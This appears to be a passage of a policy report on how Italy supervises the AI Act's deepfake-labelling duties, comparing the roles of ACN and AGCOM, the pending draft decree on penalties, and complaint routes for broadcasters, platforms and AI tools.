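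People may also overlook a label that is still there. In user tests of the EU icons, the basic icon did better on every measure when it came with a text label such as "modified". The Commission gives no figures in its account, but the finding is a good reason for broadcasters to add a word or two to the symbol. The finding is about how well people recognise the labels and doesn't show whether they then trust the content less.

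The code combines several kinds of mark, so that a watermark may survive when someone deletes the metadata. In its press release, the European Commission (2026) also argues that people have a right to know when AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read, especially if it can shape public debate. That is a good reason to require labels from professional media even if others evade them, but it does little to stop an anonymous uploader who removes every mark on purpose. Viewers and fact-checkers therefore cannot treat the absence of a label as evidence that a clip is genuine.

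## Who supervises labelling in Italy and what AGCOM can do

The National Cybersecurity Agency (Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, ACN) supervises the labelling duties of Article 50 in Italy. AGCOM cannot enforce those duties, but it can act against some of the same content under its own rules on news, platforms and elections. None of those rules requires an AI label. ACN's power to impose fines is uncertain because the decree meant to grant it was still a draft in July 2026.

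### How Article 20 divides the work

Italy has two national AI authorities under Article 20 of Law 132/2025. ACN, the market surveillance authority, checks compliance with the AI Act, carries out inspections and imposes penalties. It is also Italy's single point of contact with the EU institutions. The Agency for Digital Italy (Agenzia per l'Italia digitale, AgID), the notifying authority, approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems. Article 50 of the AI Act requires no certificate, so AgID is the wrong place to send a complaint about a missing label.

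The Bank of Italy, the stock market regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS are also market surveillance authorities, but only for certain high-risk systems in finance. A bank that publishes an unlabelled deepfake advertisement therefore falls under ACN for Article 50. The draft decree, which Certifico reproduces, adds the data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, to the list of market surveillance authorities, but the list does not include AGCOM. In its opinion of 29 July 2026, the Garante Privacy (2026) noted that its role is limited to Article 74(8) of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems in fields such as policing and border control.

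AGCOM also keeps its powers over television because they come from the audiovisual code, even though the saving clause in Article 20(4) does not mention broadcasting. Article 20(3) requires the AI authorities to cooperate with independent authorities, so AGCOM and ACN can already pass cases to each other.

### The decree on ACN's powers

Article 24 of the law gave the government twelve months, until 10 October 2026, to adopt decrees that grant the authorities the AI Act's supervisory, inspection and penalty powers. The general law on implementing EU rules can extend such a deadline by three months in some circumstances.

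The cabinet gave preliminary approval to the draft, government act 421, on 10 June, and the government sent it to the Senate on 3 July. In the covering letter, Luca Ciriani, the minister for relations with Parliament, asked the committees to start work before several required opinions had arrived, including ACN's, so that the provisions could come into force as soon as possible. A Chamber committee heard evidence on 21 July, and the data protection authority gave its opinion on 29 July. There was no sign of a final decree by early December 2026. Anyone who receives a demand from ACN should check Normattiva for a final decree before relying on the draft's article numbers.

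The delay matters because Article 99 of the AI Act sets the maximum fines but leaves member states to set the rules on penalties. Under Italy's general statute on administrative penalties, Law 689/1981, nobody can be fined except under a law that was in force before the breach. The duty to label applies whether or not ACN can impose fines, but a broadcaster that aired an unlabelled deepfake in September could argue that ACN cannot fine it, even if the decree arrives later. ACN could reply that Article 20 already makes it responsible for penalties and that the AI Act itself defines the breach and the maximum fine. The broadcaster's argument looks stronger, since Parliament is unlikely to have ordered a decree on penalty powers if ACN already had them in full.

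The draft would let ACN open a case after a complaint that is not manifestly unfounded, a report from another authority, a serious incident or a check of its own. A decree by ACN's director general would set the complaints procedure. For breaches that cause little harm or danger, ACN could choose a milder measure instead of a fine:

- It could order the company to end the breach and not repeat it, and set a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, the fine could rise by up to a third, within the legal maximum.
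- If the breach had already ended, ACN could publish a statement naming the company and what it did.

Individuals with duties under the AI Act, such as freelance video makers and influencers who act as deployers in their own right, would face half the range of fines that applies to companies. A company's directors and shareholders would not face personal fines for its breach.

The draft's provisions on the supervisory system mention AGCOM only in a saving clause in Article 12, which covers the committee that coordinates the AI authorities. The clause preserves AGCOM's powers as Digital Services Coordinator. The draft provides for agreements between ACN and the financial regulators, and between ACN and the data protection authority, on systems that are not high-risk. It provides for no such agreement with AGCOM, although deepfakes on television and online platforms are an obvious reason to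 have one. AGCOM's clearest way to get involved would be to report a case to ACN.

### The label reportedly announced in June 2026

The Consiglio dei Ministri did not mention a mandatory AI label when it announced the two draft decrees of 10 June 2026, though readers may come across a claim that the government announced one that month. Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (2026) summarised the decrees as dealing with security, training, and civil and criminal liability. None of the five chapters of act 421 is about the media. The European Commission published its code of practice on labelling on the same day, which may have caused the confusion. The drafts had received only preliminary approval, so even a labelling duty in them would not yet have been law.

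### A complaint about television

If a channel's own staff made the clip of the minister in the earlier half-hour bulletin and aired it without a label, a viewer could complain to ACN. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the market surveillance authority, which in this case is ACN. ACN would check whether the channel disclosed the deepfake clearly and in time. If not, it could fine the channel up to the AI Act's maximum, although the doubt about the decree applies here too.

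The viewer can also write to AGCOM. Article 6(2)(e) of the audiovisual code bans methods and techniques capable of manipulating the content of news in a way the viewer cannot recognise. The article does not mention AI, though the deleted clause would have added a reference to it. A fabricated statement by a minister is still a plain example of what the article prohibits. AGCOM can order the channel to stop. Under Law 249/1997, which created AGCOM, disobeying its orders carries a fine of €10,329 to €258,228.

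A clear label would normally satisfy ACN, and it would also help the channel with AGCOM, because viewers could then recognise the manipulation. But the two authorities would be examining different things, since Article 6(2)(e) covers deceptive editing done without AI and does not cover an unlabelled deepfake in a quiz show.

AGCOM's rule is most useful where Article 50 does not apply to the broadcaster, as with the news agency's unlabelled clip or the resident's fake video of the mayor. The ban on manipulated news covers whatever the channel broadcasts, whoever made it, so AGCOM could still act in both cases. The channel might reply that it was also deceived, so its checks before broadcast would be important.

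### A complaint about a large platform

If a company uploads an unlabelled deepfake to a large video platform, ACN can pursue the company as the deployer. Action against the platform depends on the Digital Services Act and on where the platform is based.

AGCOM can supervise platforms based in Italy and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. If a complaint concerns a platform based elsewhere in the EU, AGCOM assesses it and forwards it, with a preliminary opinion, to the coordinator in that country. Only the European Commission supervises very large platforms' duty to reduce systemic risks, and it can also impose fines of up to 6%.

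Forwarding complaints has achieved little. In the 2026 annual speech to Parliament, AGCOM's president reported about 170 complaints under the Digital Services Act in 2025, all about platforms based outside Italy. Almost none led to a significant result. Most were about how platforms treated users, such as disproportionate measures or missing explanations, and the president did not list unlabelled AI content among the subjects.

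AGCOM also issued two orders against illegal content under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act and four orders for information under Article 10. An Article 9 order would rarely work for a missing label because, under Recital 136 of the AI Act, the labelling requirement should not influence whether content is judged illegal. A harmless synthetic street scene remains lawful even if a company breached Article 50 of the AI Act by not labelling it. To issue an Article 9 order, AGCOM would need another ground of illegality, such as the deepfake crime.

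When AGCOM has a specific legal basis, it can issue orders and fine companies that do not comply. It fined Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, €14.2 million for not complying with an order under anti-piracy rules, and Cloudflare has challenged the decision in court. No comparable Italian statute lets AGCOM order content to be labelled or removed merely because it lacks an AI label.

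The audiovisual code adds little to AGCOM's powers over labelling. The platform duties in Article 42 concern harmful and criminal videos, not missing labels. Article 41 allows AGCOM to restrict content from platforms based in other EU countries, for purposes such as protecting minors and consumers. Neither article mentions AI. AGCOM can encourage platforms to adopt codes of conduct. These codes could include labelling, but they would not bind platforms that did not sign up.

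In April 2026, ruling in a dispute over age checks for pornography, the regional administrative court of Lazio confirmed that AGCOM can regulate services based in other EU member states. It also held that AGCOM must apply the procedures of the e-commerce directive differently. A national rule on AI labels for foreign platforms would probably face the same procedural problem.

For someone whose face or voice appears in a deepfake, reporting it to the platform is likely to be faster than complaining to a regulator. AGCOM has given trusted flagger status to ten of sixteen applicants, and platforms must give priority to their reports of illegal content. Most of the ten work on matters such as privacy, material shared without consent, copyright and fraud. They can help when a deepfake's content is illegal, but not when it only lacks a label.

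### A complaint about an AI tool

When an AI tool produces images or audio without a machine-readable mark, the complaint is against the tool's provider, and AGCOM has no role. ACN is the general authority, but Article 75 of the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office supervisory powers where the same company developed both the tool and the general-purpose model it runs on. An Italian start-up that builds a voice-cloning tool on another company's model would normally fall under ACN, while a large developer's own chatbot would fall under the AI Office. The draft decree does not change the AI Office's powers. Because the AI Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, a complainant should check the current version of Article 75. Casalini, Stringhi and Zampone (2026), in *Osservatorio 2 2026*, identify the amending act as Regulation 2026/1744.

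The maximum fine for providers is the same as for deployers. The draft decree would also give ACN the powers in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, so ACN could order the provider to correct the tool. Viewers cannot see whether such a mark is missing, so these complaints are more likely to come from fact-checkers or competitors who have tested the tool.

### Elections and influencers

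Law 28/2000 gives political parties fair access to radio and television but does not mention AI. AGCOM applies it by measuring how long politicians speak and, as in the 2026 referendum campaign, how visible they are in news programmes. A channel could air an unlabelled synthetic video of a candidate and still give every party its proper share of time. AGCOM has asked the government and Parliament to reform the law, partly because digital media have become so important, but they had not done so by the time of the 2026 speech.

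The EU regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, requires advertisers that target people online using personal data to disclose whether they used an AI system to target or deliver the advertisement. This disclosure helps voters understand why they are seeing the advertisement, but it does not cover whether the candidate in the picture is synthetic, so Article 50 remains the relevant rule for the image.

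AGCOM updated its guidelines for influencers in July 2025 and added a code of conduct. For 2026 it planned to look for hidden advertising, undeclared sponsorship and misuse of platforms' disclosure tools, especially for gambling, tobacco and health products. AI labels were not among the priorities in the president's speech. If an influencer promotes a skin cream with an undisclosed deepfake of a doctor and hides the sponsor's payment, AGCOM can deal with the hidden advertising and ACN with the deepfake.

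### What AGCOM has done and what its experts recommend

The president's speech described one case in which AGCOM used its powers on AI-generated content, and it concerned news summaries rather than labels. At the request of FIEG, the Italian newspaper publishers' federation, AGCOM asked the Commission to look into AI summaries of news under Article 65 of the Digital Services Act. AGCOM was concerned that these summaries, made without consent or payment, draw readers away from newspapers' websites and so threaten media pluralism. Germany's coordinator took a similar step. AGCOM can therefore raise an AI problem without being an AI authority, but the Commission makes the decision.

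The speech presented the Digital Services Act as a practical tool for many questions about AI and contained no request for power to enforce Article 50. AGCOM's committee of AI experts went further in *Rapporto del Comitato sull'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Renda, de Minico, Imperiali et al., 2026). The committee accepts that the law did not expressly designate AGCOM as an AI supervisor, but de Minico argues that AGCOM has an "indirect" basis for acting, through the Digital Services Act, whenever someone uses AI to spread illegal content on platforms within its remit. AGCOM could then use its ordinary powers to supervise, give orders and impose penalties.

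This argument works for a deepfake used in a fraud but does little for labelling. If the content is lawful apart from the missing label, AGCOM has no illegal content on which to base its powers. For the largest platforms, the remaining route is their duty to reduce systemic risks, which is for the Commission to enforce.

In a chapter on the media, Imperiali calls for mandatory labelling of AI-generated content. In another chapter, Giovanni Boccia Artieri recommends systems for labelling content and tracing its origin, and rapid responses to harmful material. The committee only advises AGCOM, and AGCOM could not create a general labelling duty by adopting the committee's report. A broader duty would need a statute that complied with EU law, a requirement the 2024 clause did not meet. Senate bill 917 would have to meet the same requirement.

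The EU is revising its audiovisual media directive. Including a labelling rule for broadcasters in the directive might be safer, because Italy would then not be adding its own rule to EU law. AGCOM contributed to the first public consultation on the revision, which closed in May 2026.

### Should AGCOM or ACN enforce labelling?

The best argument for AGCOM is its independence. ACN answers to the prime minister's office, while the two chambers of Parliament elect four of AGCOM's five board members. Numerico (2026), in *Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*, told the Chamber's transport committee that ACN and AgID were cumbersome and not autonomous from the government. The criticism applies especially to political deepfakes. If a channel aired a synthetic clip of the prime minister and called it satire, an agency under the prime minister would have to decide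 whether the disclosure was adequate, and even a correct decision might look partisan.

AGCOM also already monitors broadcasts and has long experience judging news programmes. ACN specialises in cybersecurity, which is more useful for testing watermarks than for deciding whether a reconstruction is journalism or drama.

One argument for ACN is that Article 50 covers a large number of companies, including advertising agencies, shops, newspapers and software companies, and many of them have little to do with AGCOM. With two enforcers, a radio station that uses its own voice-cloning tool might have to answer to both over the same recording. A parliamentary text on the website of Deputati PD, the Democratic Party's group in the Chamber, makes a related objection to a bill that would have given AGCOM powers over AI. It warns of conflicts with ACN, AgID and the EU's AI Office, and of uncertainty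 over which controls and penalties apply.

AGCOM's poor results with platform complaints reflect the rule that a platform's home country supervises it. They are little guide to how AGCOM would treat an Italian television channel, so they support the case for ACN less than they may seem to.

ACN is the better choice for supervising AI tools and ordinary companies, but the case for AGCOM is stronger for broadcasters, especially when the content is political. Without changing Article 20, Italy could gain much of the benefit through an agreement for AGCOM to monitor broadcasts, refer missing labels to ACN and advise on whether a programme is news or satire. This would bring in AGCOM's knowledge of the media, but the concern about independence would remain because ACN would still make the final decision.
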